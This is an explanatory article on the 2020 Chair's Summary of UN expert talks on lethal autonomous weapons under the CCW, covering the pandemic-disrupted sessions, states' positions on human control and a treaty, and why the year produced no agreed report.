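# The Chair's Summary of the 2020 UN Expert Talks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

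## What was the expert group asked to do in 2020, and how did the pandemic disrupt it?

The Chairperson's Summary of 2020 (the 2020 Summary) is a United Nations working paper on that year's talks between governments about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are broadly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia wrote it as chair of the talks. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.7, dated 19 April 2021, almost seven months after the only session the group managed to hold in 2020.

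### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol covers incendiary weapons, and another pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The states that have joined are called High Contracting Parties. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, counted 125 of them.

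States began to discuss LAWS under the CCW in 2014, in informal meetings. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work. The group is open to every CCW state, and observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also take part, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter on 2019 in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. In practice it is closer to a diplomatic conference than to the small panel of specialists its name suggests. Its founding task, agreed in 2016, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning LAWS. States deliberately kept the task loose because, after three years of informal talks, they still held very different views of what the problem was.

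The CCW works by consensus, which means states adopt a text only if no participating state objects. Ray Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, a report for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, calls this "consensus-as-unanimity" and gives an example from the treaty's annual meeting in November 2019. Most delegations that commented on incendiary weapons condemned their effects or voiced concern, and many wanted the subject back on the formal agenda, but public opposition from two countries was enough to keep it off. The same rule applies to the GGE's recommendations, so an agreed GGE text can go only as far as the least willing participating state will accept.

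By the end of 2019 the group had agreed on one substantive product, the 11 Guiding Principles. It had agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the High Contracting Parties endorsed the set that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principle added in 2019 is that interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of such weapons is lawful, with the amount of interaction depending on the setting and the weapon. Other principles cover the legal review of new weapons, hacking and proliferation, and the protection of peaceful technology. Another is that policymakers should not treat these machines as persons, and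 the last is that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

None of this bans a weapon or specifies how much human control is enough. The phrase "human control" was already disputed. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the United States delegation insisted on removing it, as a stand-alone phrase, from the group's 2019 report.

### The task for 2020 and 2021

The November 2019 meeting also set the GGE's work for the next two years. The group was to consider the Guiding Principles, its own earlier conclusions and further work on the legal, technological and military sides of the subject. It was to use these as the basis for recommendations, agreed by consensus, on the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of the "normative and operational framework" for LAWS. The recommendations were due by the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Review Conferences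 take place about every five years and can set new mandates, so a timely recommendation could have led directly to a negotiation.

The phrase "normative and operational framework" could describe a treaty, a political declaration or a collection of good military practice, and states wanted different things. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) lists Ireland, Italy and Switzerland among a handful of states that favoured a political declaration, while Russia and the United States opposed both a binding instrument and political measures, arguing that existing law suffices. Even the word "development" seems to have been agreed only after dispute. Laura Bruun's SIPRI chapter on 2020, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, quotes the mandate from the GGE's own 2019 report with "and development" in square brackets, the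 usual UN sign for wording that delegations have yet to settle. The November decision, as Acheson quotes it, keeps the words without the brackets. Campaigners were not impressed by the result. *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, a commentary by Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, used the phrase in a heading and added "what?!".

The number of meeting days was also not fixed. Acheson and Article 36, both writing about the November decision itself, give ten days for 2020 and a further ten to twenty for 2021. Human Rights Watch later wrote that states agreed to 20 days over the two years, which was the lower end of the plan.

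### Lost sessions and written commentaries

The group planned to meet in Geneva for ten days in 2020, in two sessions on 22–26 June and 10–14 August, chaired by Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia. According to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the June session was cancelled because of Covid-19. The organisers also dropped the August dates and rescheduled the first session for 21–25 September and the second for 2–6 November.

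Kārkliņš kept the work going in writing. He invited states to submit commentaries by 1 August on how they would put the guiding principles into practice at the national level. Several governments missed the deadline, including Italy and Israel, whose papers are dated 31 August, and the United States, whose paper is dated 1 September. His question was cautious, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban treaty, objected to its premise. In its May commentary, the coalition said the principles were never meant to be an end in themselves, or to supply the structure or outcome of the CCW's work.

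How many contributions came in depends on who is counting, and what:

- Bruun has 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM, a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations.
- Human Rights Watch has 30 submissions from states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The list in its notes in fact comes to 31: 28 states writing singly, the NAM, a joint paper by nine states, and the ICRC.
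- Elizabeth Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ weapons*, an analysis for Article 36, also has 30, but she counts only papers from states. Human Rights Watch's list gives the same number once the ICRC drops out.

Bruun points readers to the UN's meeting website for the papers, while Minor also mentions texts circulated by email, which may explain part of the gap. Human Rights Watch's list names 34 states, a little over a quarter of the CCW's membership, including six that joined the nine-state paper but sent nothing of their own. The rest of the NAM was represented only through the bloc's paper. Russia, which later stayed away from the September session, sent a commentary.

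Minor's analysis is the most useful guide to what the papers contained, though she advocates regulation and warns that the states she cites may not share her interpretation. At least 14 commentaries raised limits on how long, or over what area, a system might operate. At least 14, not necessarily the same ones, mentioned technical means of keeping control of a weapon after launch, such as a communication link, recall or self-destruction. More than ten dealt with whether users can predict what a system will do. Switzerland, for example, was uneasy about systems that might "evolve", and Sweden about systems that "set their own goals". Israel and the United States, by contrast, described weapons as tools for carrying out human intent. Cuba, Panama, Portugal and the NAM were among those opposed to machines making life-and-death decisions.

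Minor resists the technical items on these lists. She sees self-destruction as one way to limit how long a weapon operates, not as a principle of control in itself, and thinks states should agree on the principles before the mechanisms. She reasons that law addresses what people do, so a rule about human action will outlast a rule about a device. That seems right, but it leaves open the harder question of how tight the limits should be. Several commentaries, including those of Finland, Israel, Japan and the Netherlands, said the answer depends on the weapon and the context.

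### What Kārkliņš found in common

By the time these papers had all arrived, the group had a new chair, Gjorgjinski, who had also chaired it in 2019 and so knew the subject and the delegations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a letter from him dated 27 August. In its opening statement at the September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the American delegation thanked him "for stepping in" and credited Kārkliņš with the "substantial body of work" before delegates.

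That body of work included a paper by Kārkliņš himself, *Commonalities in national commentaries on guiding principles*. UNODA dates it 1 September, Reaching Critical Will 15 September. Bruun extracts six points on which he found the contributions in agreement:

1. IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
2. The Guiding Principles hold for the whole life cycle of a weapon.
3. States have more work to do to determine what type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.
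4. States need national measures to ensure that they can use LAWS lawfully.
5. When states carry out legal reviews of new weapons, they must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of these technologies. (Such reviews are a duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the provision from which Minor's organisation takes its name.)
6. The CCW continues to be the appropriate framework for the subject.

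The six points contain less new agreement than it might seem. The first and last repeat Guiding Principles that the same states had endorsed ten months before, and the fifth builds on another. Kārkliņš had invited states to describe their national measures, so they were likely to agree on the fourth point, that such measures matter. On the third, states agreed that they still lacked an answer. Minor still considers this significant because states had at least agreed on where the substantive work lay and that human involvement affects whether a weapon's use is legal. A sceptic could reply that states could have agreed to keep working on human control years earlier.

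States disagreed about the standing of the Guiding Principles. Finland and France considered them ready for use at the national level, while the NAM held that they needed further work. Bruun identifies three other matters as the most divisive and most discussed: how to ensure that LAWS comply with international law, how to prevent an accountability gap, in which a weapon does unlawful harm and no person is held responsible, and what type and degree of human–machine interaction lawful use requires. The question underlying all these disagreements, which had split the group from the beginning, was whether existing law is adequate or LAWS require new law.

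### One session out of two

Days before the September session, states still disagreed about the format, so it was uncertain whether the session would go ahead. It took place in Room XIX of the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Each delegation could have one person in the room, and others followed or spoke online. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020) describes it as the first CCW meeting to allow virtual participation.

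Attendance was low. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) lists 56 participating states, against an average of 90 at the eight earlier CCW meetings on the subject, and attributes the drop mostly to registration opening only days before. Of the convention's 125 states parties, 55 took part. Human Rights Watch describes all 56 participants as states parties, but Egypt had signed the convention without becoming a party. Forty-six of the states present spoke.

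The agenda kept the five items of 2019: the challenges LAWS pose to IHL, the search for common concepts, the human element in the use of force, military applications, and policy options. A new sixth item covered the consensus recommendations that the group was due to give the Review Conference. Kārkliņš, a former chair, presented his commonalities paper. Gjorgjinski proposed splitting the work into legal, technological and military streams, but this did not happen in 2020, and the meeting made no decisions.

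Assessments of the year differ. UNODA's *Developments and trends, 2020* reports that the group made progress in its substantive work through hybrid and virtual meetings. Bruun is more critical, arguing that discussion of formalities largely displaced discussion of LAWS in 2020. Bruun's view fits the formal talks better, since they took up only five of their ten scheduled days and produced no recommendation. The best evidence for UNODA's view is the commentaries, most of which reached the chair before the Geneva meetings began.

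The second session did not take place in 2020. A draft programme of work was available by 27 October, less than a week before the session was due to open, but the worsening pandemic then forced another postponement. The CCW's annual meeting, scheduled for 11–13 November with the GGE's report on its agenda, was not held either, partly because of a dispute over the status of the September session. On 1 February 2021, Reaching Critical Will still listed the GGE's second session as postponed "until further notice".

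States did not agree on the 2021 programme of work, meeting dates and office-holders until April of that year, when they did so in writing. Gjorgjinski's 2020 Summary came out on 19 April, about eight months before the Review Conference. The next formal session was set for August, with Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium as chair.

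## What does the summary record?

Gjorgjinski wrote the 2020 Summary in numbered paragraphs and reprinted the 11 Guiding Principles in an annex that begins on page 13. He drew on the September session and on written submissions that governments and the ICRC had sent beforehand. Human Rights Watch quotes the Summary in its report on the session and describes the contents as his "personal observations" of the session and the submissions. He had also summarised the talks a year earlier, in an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, where he said he was writing "from the Chair's point of view".

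The paragraphs that Human Rights Watch cites seem to follow the order of the session's agenda, with IHL at paragraph 7 and the human element at paragraphs 27 to 30. But Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and it mostly quotes passages about human control. It quotes nothing from Gjorgjinski on the military uses of these weapons, or on the choice between a treaty and something weaker. The evidence on those subjects, and for nearly all the names of states, comes from the delegations' own statements and from Bruun's account for SIPRI.

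### Challenges to humanitarian law

The session's first substantive item was the challenge that lethal autonomous weapons systems pose to international humanitarian law. On the old question of whether existing law is enough, Bruun lists Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those who thought it was, and Brazil and Venezuela among those who did not.

Much of the argument concerned three duties. Distinction means telling military targets from civilians, proportionality means weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and precautions are the feasible steps an attacker takes to reduce that harm. Sri Lanka said nobody could expect a machine to replicate the careful decisions these duties require. Italy thought "only human judgment" could apply them in a specific environment. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement worried that autonomy makes it harder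 for users to foresee what a weapon will do.

In paragraph 7, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, Gjorgjinski reported a "widely held view" that, under IHL, there must be "human control, involvement or judgement over weapons and the use of force". He also saw an "emerging consensus" that states cannot lawfully use "fully autonomous weapon systems beyond human control". Human Rights Watch notes that he took no stand on prohibiting such systems.

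The American position on the same agenda item seems at first to contradict the first finding. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States told the group that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". On this view, the purpose of the law is to ensure that weapons are used consistently with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is at most a means to that end. The delegation also asked the group to examine how three uses of autonomy could be lawful. In one, a weapon selects and engages targets even though its operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target".

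Yet the first finding is true whether or not the United States agrees with it, because a widely held view need not be unanimous. The United States could be a dissenter. It could also be part of the majority, because Gjorgjinski wrote "control, involvement or judgement", and a government that rejects "control" may accept "judgement". A reader can't tell from the wording which is right, or how many states dissented. The phrase "over weapons and the use of force" is also broad enough for states to accept even if they differed on what humans should control. According to Human Rights Watch, Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force, most delegations that took up the point spoke of control over weapons systems, and Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted both.

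The "emerging consensus" has a different weakness. The United States, in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), called these weapons "tools for human use", however many autonomous functions they have. If that is right, hardly any real weapon is beyond human control, since a person always decides to launch it. A state could then join the consensus without giving up any weapons. The group also has not yet reached the consensus that the CCW requires for decisions, and Russia did not attend the talks.

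Delegations agreed more on how each government should put the Guiding Principles into practice at home. The written submissions that Gjorgjinski drew on had answered a question about this, but the details here come from Bruun and the American delegation, not the 2020 Summary. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States proposed risk assessments, adequate training and more use of legal advisers. Most delegations also considered legal reviews of new weapons critical. Chile and Switzerland pointed out that states disclose little about how they conduct these reviews and that LAWS are technically difficult to review.

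The United States set out its own version in a later statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. It wanted lawyers to advise regularly while a weapon is in development, and states to review modified weapons and new uses of old ones. It also wanted reviewers to learn a weapon's likely effects from realistic testing. The delegation proposed to ensure accountability through a clear chain of command, military discipline, rigorous testing and training, and written procedures for holding commanders and operators responsible for their actions. Bruun adds that Brazil, Germany and the United States suggested also considering the accountability of designers and developers.

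### Characterising the weapons

The second item was a shared description of LAWS. The Netherlands said that the group had made less progress on this than on any other topic, and states disagreed on whether they needed a working definition at all. Germany and Ireland argued that lethality should not be a defining feature, because it lies in how people use a system and not in the system itself. Austria, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States supported them. Bruun also found agreement that autonomy is a matter of degree, that elements of human control should guide any definition, and that a definition should not depend on a particular technology.

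The American delegation showed why definitions are hard using the example of a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks by itself. If an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends the same missile to loiter over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds, the missile counts as autonomous. The delegation then asked states that called LAWS inherently unpredictable whether they were objecting to the weapon or to an assumption about how people would use it.

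That question matters for the 2020 Summary because Gjorgjinski returned to predictability repeatedly. Human Rights Watch finds it in paragraphs 1, 20, 22, 25(a) and 29, both as a characteristic of human control and as a requirement for compliance with IHL. The American point works well for the tank missile, whose user can make its effects more predictable by choosing a target or a smaller area. It works less well for a system that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the machine is then part of the uncertainty. Argentina asked for restrictions on self-learning in weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020), wanted to prohibit systems that nobody can meaningfully control, such as one that "changes its mode of operation".

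Bias in data is another problem that can lie in the system itself. Gjorgjinski wrote that it "may have potentially negative implications for compliance with IHL". The passage, which Human Rights Watch quotes in shortened form, then mentions effects that "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial biases". "Diminish" is surprising here, and it leaves room for the view that technology could reduce prejudice as well as spread it.

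### The human element

According to Bruun, states regarded the third item, the human role in the use of force, as the most important. They agreed that human control is a means of complying with IHL and not an end in itself, that it depends heavily on context, and that it is a process that continues throughout a weapon's life. They disagreed about what to call it. Brazil and a largely European group preferred "human control", while the United Kingdom and the United States favoured "human–machine teaming".

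Gjorgjinski's language is firmest in paragraph 27. As Human Rights Watch quotes it, the use of force "must reflect human agency and human intention", and people must make the judgements needed to authorise it. Operators, particularly those in the chain of command, must also know a system well enough to be confident that it "will function as intended in a particular attack". This second requirement is more demanding because it concerns a particular attack. A commander who knows that a system usually works would also need to know enough about how it will behave where and when it is used.

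In paragraph 30, on practical limits, Gjorgjinski wrote that "several delegations" saw value in being able to set boundaries on a system's "duration of operation, range of operation and the functions that can operate autonomously". Such boundaries help a user to judge whether a given use would be lawful. The effects of a system that runs for ten minutes over open sea are far easier to predict than those of one that moves around a city for a week. The paragraph also covers understanding the machine and its surroundings, being able to intervene, and exercising control close in time to the attack. Elsewhere, his description of how people and machines should interact includes a person's ability to "deactivate or override" a weapon while it is operating. Several states had asked for something similar. Argentina wanted people to be able to abort an operation at any point, and France wanted communication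 links that last throughout a weapon's deployment.

Gjorgjinski writes of "several" delegations, while Human Rights Watch says "a large number" spoke in favour of limits on time and area. It names eight: Austria, Belgium, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland. A joint paper by nine states also asked for such limits, and its other sponsors (Brazil, Chile, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand) bring the total to 13 governments. The comparison is not exact, because Gjorgjinski's paragraph covers more than time and area, but a chair and a campaigner can clearly describe much the same support in very different words.

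Human Rights Watch also supplies the best-known figures for the session. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful human control". The names in its notes do add up to 30 and 16. Even so, the numbers need some care:

- They are minimums. Sri Lanka is not among the 30, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020) credits it with observing that human control is fundamental.
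- The total of 46 is itself open to question. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has only 41 states, and lacks New Zealand and Norway, both of which Human Rights Watch counts among the 30.
- The 16 include states that mentioned "meaningful human control" as a term that they "or others embraced", which is a lower bar than endorsing it.
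- Using the term is not the same as wanting a treaty. France, India, Japan and the Netherlands are all among the 30, and all four opposed moving to treaty negotiations.

Australia, China, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States are not among the 30. So the figures are good evidence that "human control" had become the usual term in the debate, and that some major military powers avoided it or used it less.

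Human Rights Watch also lists 13 states, from Argentina to Turkey, as objecting to the use of autonomous weapons against people. Later in the same report, it says the 13 have serious concerns about delegating life-and-death decisions. These are different objections, because a state could insist that a person approve every lethal strike and still not object to a machine that helps find human targets.

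### Military applications

Delegates remained divided on the fourth item. Those from the NAM warned of arms races, hacking and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups. Pakistan argued that a country will go to war more readily if it need not fear losing its own soldiers. Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States, all of which Bruun describes as developing autonomous weapons, expected the weapons to improve decisions, reduce human error and give access to dangerous places.

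In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), the United States based its case on weapons already in service. It cited its own systems for clearing mines and shooting down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and thanked the Netherlands for describing its experience with the Goalkeeper system. It asked the group to list ways in which autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. The two camps were largely addressing different questions. Evidence about accuracy cannot answer Pakistan's argument, because a more accurate weapon might spare civilians in a given battle and still make battles more frequent.

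Bruun reports that states agreed to limit the use of autonomous weapons, not the technology. That is hard to reconcile with Chile's proposal, at the same session, to prohibit the "design, development, or deployment" of weapons that people cannot control. States probably agreed on civilian technology and on the general idea of preventing misuse, but not on whether some weapons should exist at all.

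### Policy options

On the fifth item, participants disagreed about what the talks should produce. The names below come from accounts of the session other than the 2020 Summary. The categories overlap, and the lists are incomplete.

| Position in September 2020 | States and groups named | Account |
|---|---|---|
| For a legally binding instrument | Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Venezuela, the Arab Group, the NAM | Human Rights Watch |
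| For a binding instrument with regulations, on the model of the blinding-lasers protocol | China | Human Rights Watch |
| A treaty is "premature" | France, Israel, the Netherlands, the United States | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Against moving to treaty negotiations | France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States | Bruun |
| A binding instrument would be counterproductive | Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States | Bruun |

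Opponents of a treaty offered alternatives, including compilations of existing IHL, collections of good practice in legal reviews, promises of greater transparency, political declarations and further guiding principles. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and other countries had already endorsed a declaration on LAWS in September 2019. Speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch granted that declarations have merit but called them insufficient here. She thought it "premature" to start on the compilations, an objection that opponents of a treaty also raised against negotiating one.

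The American delegation gave two reasons for its preference. It said that form must follow function, so states should settle the substance before choosing between a treaty and anything else. It also feared that technical change would make a treaty's conclusions obsolete, and preferred formats that states could keep revising. Pakistan and Colombia drew the opposite conclusion from the speed of technical change, and Colombia wanted binding rules in place before anyone fields such weapons. The American side worried that a rule adopted too early might fit the technology badly, and the other side that a rule adopted too late would require armies to give up weapons they already rely on. The American objection is strongest against a treaty that lists technical features, and weaker against one that regulates what people do with weapons, which the United States itself had emphasized in its example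 of the tank missile.

Human Rights Watch concludes from the session that a majority of CCW states parties agree on the need for a new treaty. The individual speeches do not show a majority. The claim probably depends on joint statements, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counts more than 65 of the convention's 125 parties as members of groups that called for a binding instrument. That is just over half, and a state may not share its group's position. India, for example, spoke against negotiating a treaty, although it belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which asked for one.

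### Recommendations on the framework

The last item was consensus recommendations on the normative and operational framework. Chile offered a list of what it saw as the core commonalities. According to Bruun, it included the need for legally binding rules and the principle that the use of LAWS is subject to IHL, international criminal law, international human rights law and the Martens Clause, which appears in the preamble of the CCW and in other treaties and appeals to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Most states welcomed Chile's attempt to find common ground, but not all of them accepted the list, which included the binding rules that several of them had opposed the day before.

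Gjorgjinski himself proposed dividing the work into legal, technological and military streams, which he wanted to help the group prepare recommendations and develop the Guiding Principles. The division matched the mandate, and specialists could make progress without first settling the argument over a treaty. That was close to what the United States wanted, and it may be why the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in November against "narrow workstreams". The campaign feared that they would distract states from the basic questions of whether some weapons are unacceptable in themselves and how to ensure meaningful human control over the rest.

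He had also proposed to hold informal consultations and to appoint "friends of the chair", delegates who help a chair by leading discussions on particular subjects. Cuba, Venezuela, Costa Rica, France, Austria and Pakistan spoke about this on 23 September. The United States supported work between sessions but acknowledged that it had to be as inclusive as possible.

Before the session closed, Gjorgjinski circulated a non-paper, an informal text without official status. Elizabeth Minor, speaking for Article 36 (2020) on the final day, welcomed its recognition that the core task was to determine which elements of human control are required by law and ethics. She thought that many states already agreed on such elements, whatever their views on a treaty, but acknowledged that the group as a whole might not share the common positions that many had identified. She encouraged the states that did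 agree to make joint submissions. When Article 36 published her speech, it said more bluntly that the forum had no consensus to negotiate a treaty.

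## Why was the summary not a consensus document?

Gjorgjinski's 2020 Summary, like the non-paper he had circulated in September, did not need anyone's approval. States did not negotiate its wording, and he did not ask them to adopt it. This explains why the Summary was not a consensus document, but not why the group, which had agreed on a report in each of the three previous years, failed to produce one for 2020.

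### Who answers for the text

According to the final report of the 2019 annual meeting (United Nations, 2019), the GGE adopts its report by consensus before submitting it to the High Contracting Parties. Reaching consensus can be slow. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) writes that the last meeting of August 2019 ran until 03:08 before delegations adopted a report that Acheson found disappointing. An adopted report is not law, but it makes recommendations that the High Contracting Parties may endorse, as they did with the Guiding Principles. Because every participating state has had the chance to block the report, none can easily disown it later.

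Gjorgjinski's process was much shorter. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2021), he wrote to states on 30 November 2020 asking for written contributions to a summary of the year's discussions, which he would submit "under the Chair's authority" to the next annual meeting. A government could therefore tell him what it wanted in the text, but could not stop him from publishing something else.

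The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the 2020 Summary as a working paper rather than an agreed report. It is the seventh in that year's series, which also includes papers by Germany, Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the United Kingdom. The agreed report of 2019 has the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2019/3, without the "WP" that marks a working paper. The equivalent series for 2020 contains an agenda and a programme of work but no report.

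### The missing companion

The 2020 Summary has no agreed report to check it against, whereas Gjorgjinski's 2019 summary accompanied one. He used the 2019 report and summary together to show how close each idea was to agreement. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he explained that four paragraphs of the report had consensus as worded and that four others marked points needing further work. The middle part of his summary covered matters that delegations had discussed without reaching consensus.

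That is a bigger problem than it sounds because Gjorgjinski reused his own sentences from 2019. That year, he credited many delegations with the view that any resort to force "must reflect human agency and human intention". Human Rights Watch quotes the same phrase from paragraph 27 of the 2020 Summary. The sentence in paragraph 30 about limiting a system's duration, range and autonomous functions is also nearly identical to one from 2019. He changed "limitations on" to "setting boundaries on" and kept "several delegations". The odd idea that biased data may "diminish" social biases also dates from 2019.

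All three passages come from the part of the 2019 summary that Gjorgjinski had set aside for matters without consensus. Some of the firmest language in the 2020 Summary was therefore first written to record points on which states had not agreed. Because the wording was reused, "several delegations" may not be a fresh count of the speakers in September 2020, which would help to explain why it sounds so much weaker than Human Rights Watch's "a large number". The quotation from paragraph 27 begins at "the use of force", so it is unclear whether he again attributed the "must" to many delegations or adopted it as his own.

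Delegations repeat themselves from year to year, and a chair who heard the same points again could reasonably describe them in the same words. But if delegations had negotiated the report, somebody would probably have asked whether the old sentence was still accurate.

### The quarrel over how to meet

The group had to meet to negotiate a report, and in 2020 states disagreed about what counted as a meeting. Bruun reports that most states, including France and the United States, stressed the need for flexibility and largely favoured continuing online or in a hybrid format. Critics, including Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela, pointed out that delegations did not all have equally good technology and that their capitals were in different time zones. Russia went furthest and argued for postponing the talks until everyone could meet in person. Before the September session, the Campaign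 to Stop Killer Robots reported that Russia had suggested waiting until 2021.

These objections matter more in a body that works by consensus, because a delegate whose connection drops when a decision is being made cannot object and so in effect consents.

States also divided differently over the format than over a treaty. France and the United States wanted the talks to continue but opposed treaty negotiations, while Pakistan and Venezuela wanted a treaty but criticised the format. Not every complaint about video links, therefore, was an attempt to avoid new rules. Of the four states that criticised the format, only Russia stayed away from the September session. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela took part despite their reservations, and Reaching Critical Will lists Pakistan's statement first among the general statements.

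Accounts differ on whether the group ever accepted the hybrid format. Bruun writes that the group "eventually agreed" to it. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the session went ahead over the objection of one High Contracting Party, which maintained that there was no consensus on the arrangements and that the subject required experts from capitals to attend in person. The UN account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and comes from the office that supports the convention's meetings. It does not name the state, but both objections fit Russia's position.

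### Russia's absence and its paper

Russia did not attend the session, the first meeting of the group it had ever missed, according to Just Security's *An enduring impasse on autonomous weapons*. The analysis, written the following week, found no public explanation for the absence. Chile's delegate told the final meeting that "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". The analysis suggests the concern may have been that Russia's absence might simply delay the work, or that it might be a first step towards leaving the group or trying to close it down. If Russia left, other technologically advanced states might refuse to accept commitments that it had not made.

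Russia later set out its view in *The Position on the Status of the Meetings in 2020* (CCW/2020/2), dated 13 April 2021, six days before the 2020 Summary. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia objected to the hybrid format and insisted that the September meeting had "no official status".

If Russia was indeed the objector in the UN's account, the case for this position is roughly that the CCW acts by consensus, and that this should include decisions on how its groups meet. If a state objects to the arrangements, officials cannot override it and then call the result a formal session. On this view, the September meeting was an informal conversation among the states that chose to come, and a summary of it can have no more standing than the conversation had.

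This argument has some merit. Consensus does little to protect an outnumbered state if the majority can change the procedure without its agreement, and Russia values the rule for that protection. In a later paper on the CCW, the Russian Federation (2024) praised the convention for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate national security interests through consensus decisions". The formalities in September were also untidy. Delegates worked from a draft agenda, and the official agenda document is dated 26 October, a month after the meeting.

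States had already decided by consensus in November 2019 that the group would meet in 2020. A defender of the session could say that it carried out that decision, and that using a video link did not affect delegates' right to meet. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs still calls it the "first session of the 2020 GGE". Russia's argument, taken to its conclusion, would give every state a veto over discussion as well as decisions. It is more persuasive as a reason not to adopt anything in a disputed format, but nobody tried to adopt anything in September.

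Bruun suggests that some states, "Russia in particular", may have wilfully exploited the formalities to halt the process. The evidence is mixed. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, CCW experts held hybrid meetings in the same fortnight on explosive remnants of war and on mines and improvised explosive devices, and each drew an objection from one High Contracting Party. If the same state objected each time, it was applying a general view of procedure rather than singling out autonomous weapons.

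On the other hand, Russia opposed new rules on autonomous weapons and so had little to lose from delay, and its procedural disputes continued after the pandemic. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, delegates at the 2024 annual meeting spent almost the whole first day on the rules of procedure, as they had the year before. Russia would confirm the rules only on the understanding that non-governmental participants had a very limited role. A government can sincerely believe in strict procedure and also find the delay convenient, so the record can't establish Russia's motive in 2020.

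### What stopped the November meetings

Reaching Critical Will attributes the postponement of the group's second session to Covid-19, and its notice *POSTPONED* (2020) gives the same reason for the annual meeting. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs also says the annual meeting was not held because of restrictions on in-person meetings. Human Rights Watch adds that disagreement over Russia's claim about the September session contributed to the last-minute postponement. It cites the April 2021 paper for that claim, so Russia must have made the argument in some form months before the paper.

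Both explanations are probably right. Health restrictions ruled out an ordinary meeting, but they had not prevented a hybrid one in September. The UN's yearbook records that members of two other disarmament treaties met online that November, those of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention on 16–20 November and those of the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 25–27 November. The cluster munitions members had approved the online format through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Russia belongs to neither treaty. The pandemic made some substitute for a normal meeting necessary, but CCW members, unlike the members of these two conventions, had not agreed on what it should be.

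### Would a full year have produced an agreed text?

Even if the November session had gone ahead, the group might not have tried to negotiate much. In 2019 Gjorgjinski had suggested that it spend 2020 on legal, technological and military questions and turn to recommendations in 2021, with the last fifth of its time reserved for negotiation alone. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work and annotations* (2020), issued a month before the annual meeting was due to open, listed the group's 2019 report for discussion but no report for 2020.

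Still, ten days in 2020 would probably have been enough to agree a report like the one from 2019. The group agreed that report after only seven days of formal meetings, although states already held the same conflicting views on a treaty. They managed it partly by leaving things out, and they passed the dispute over the word "development" on to the annual meeting.

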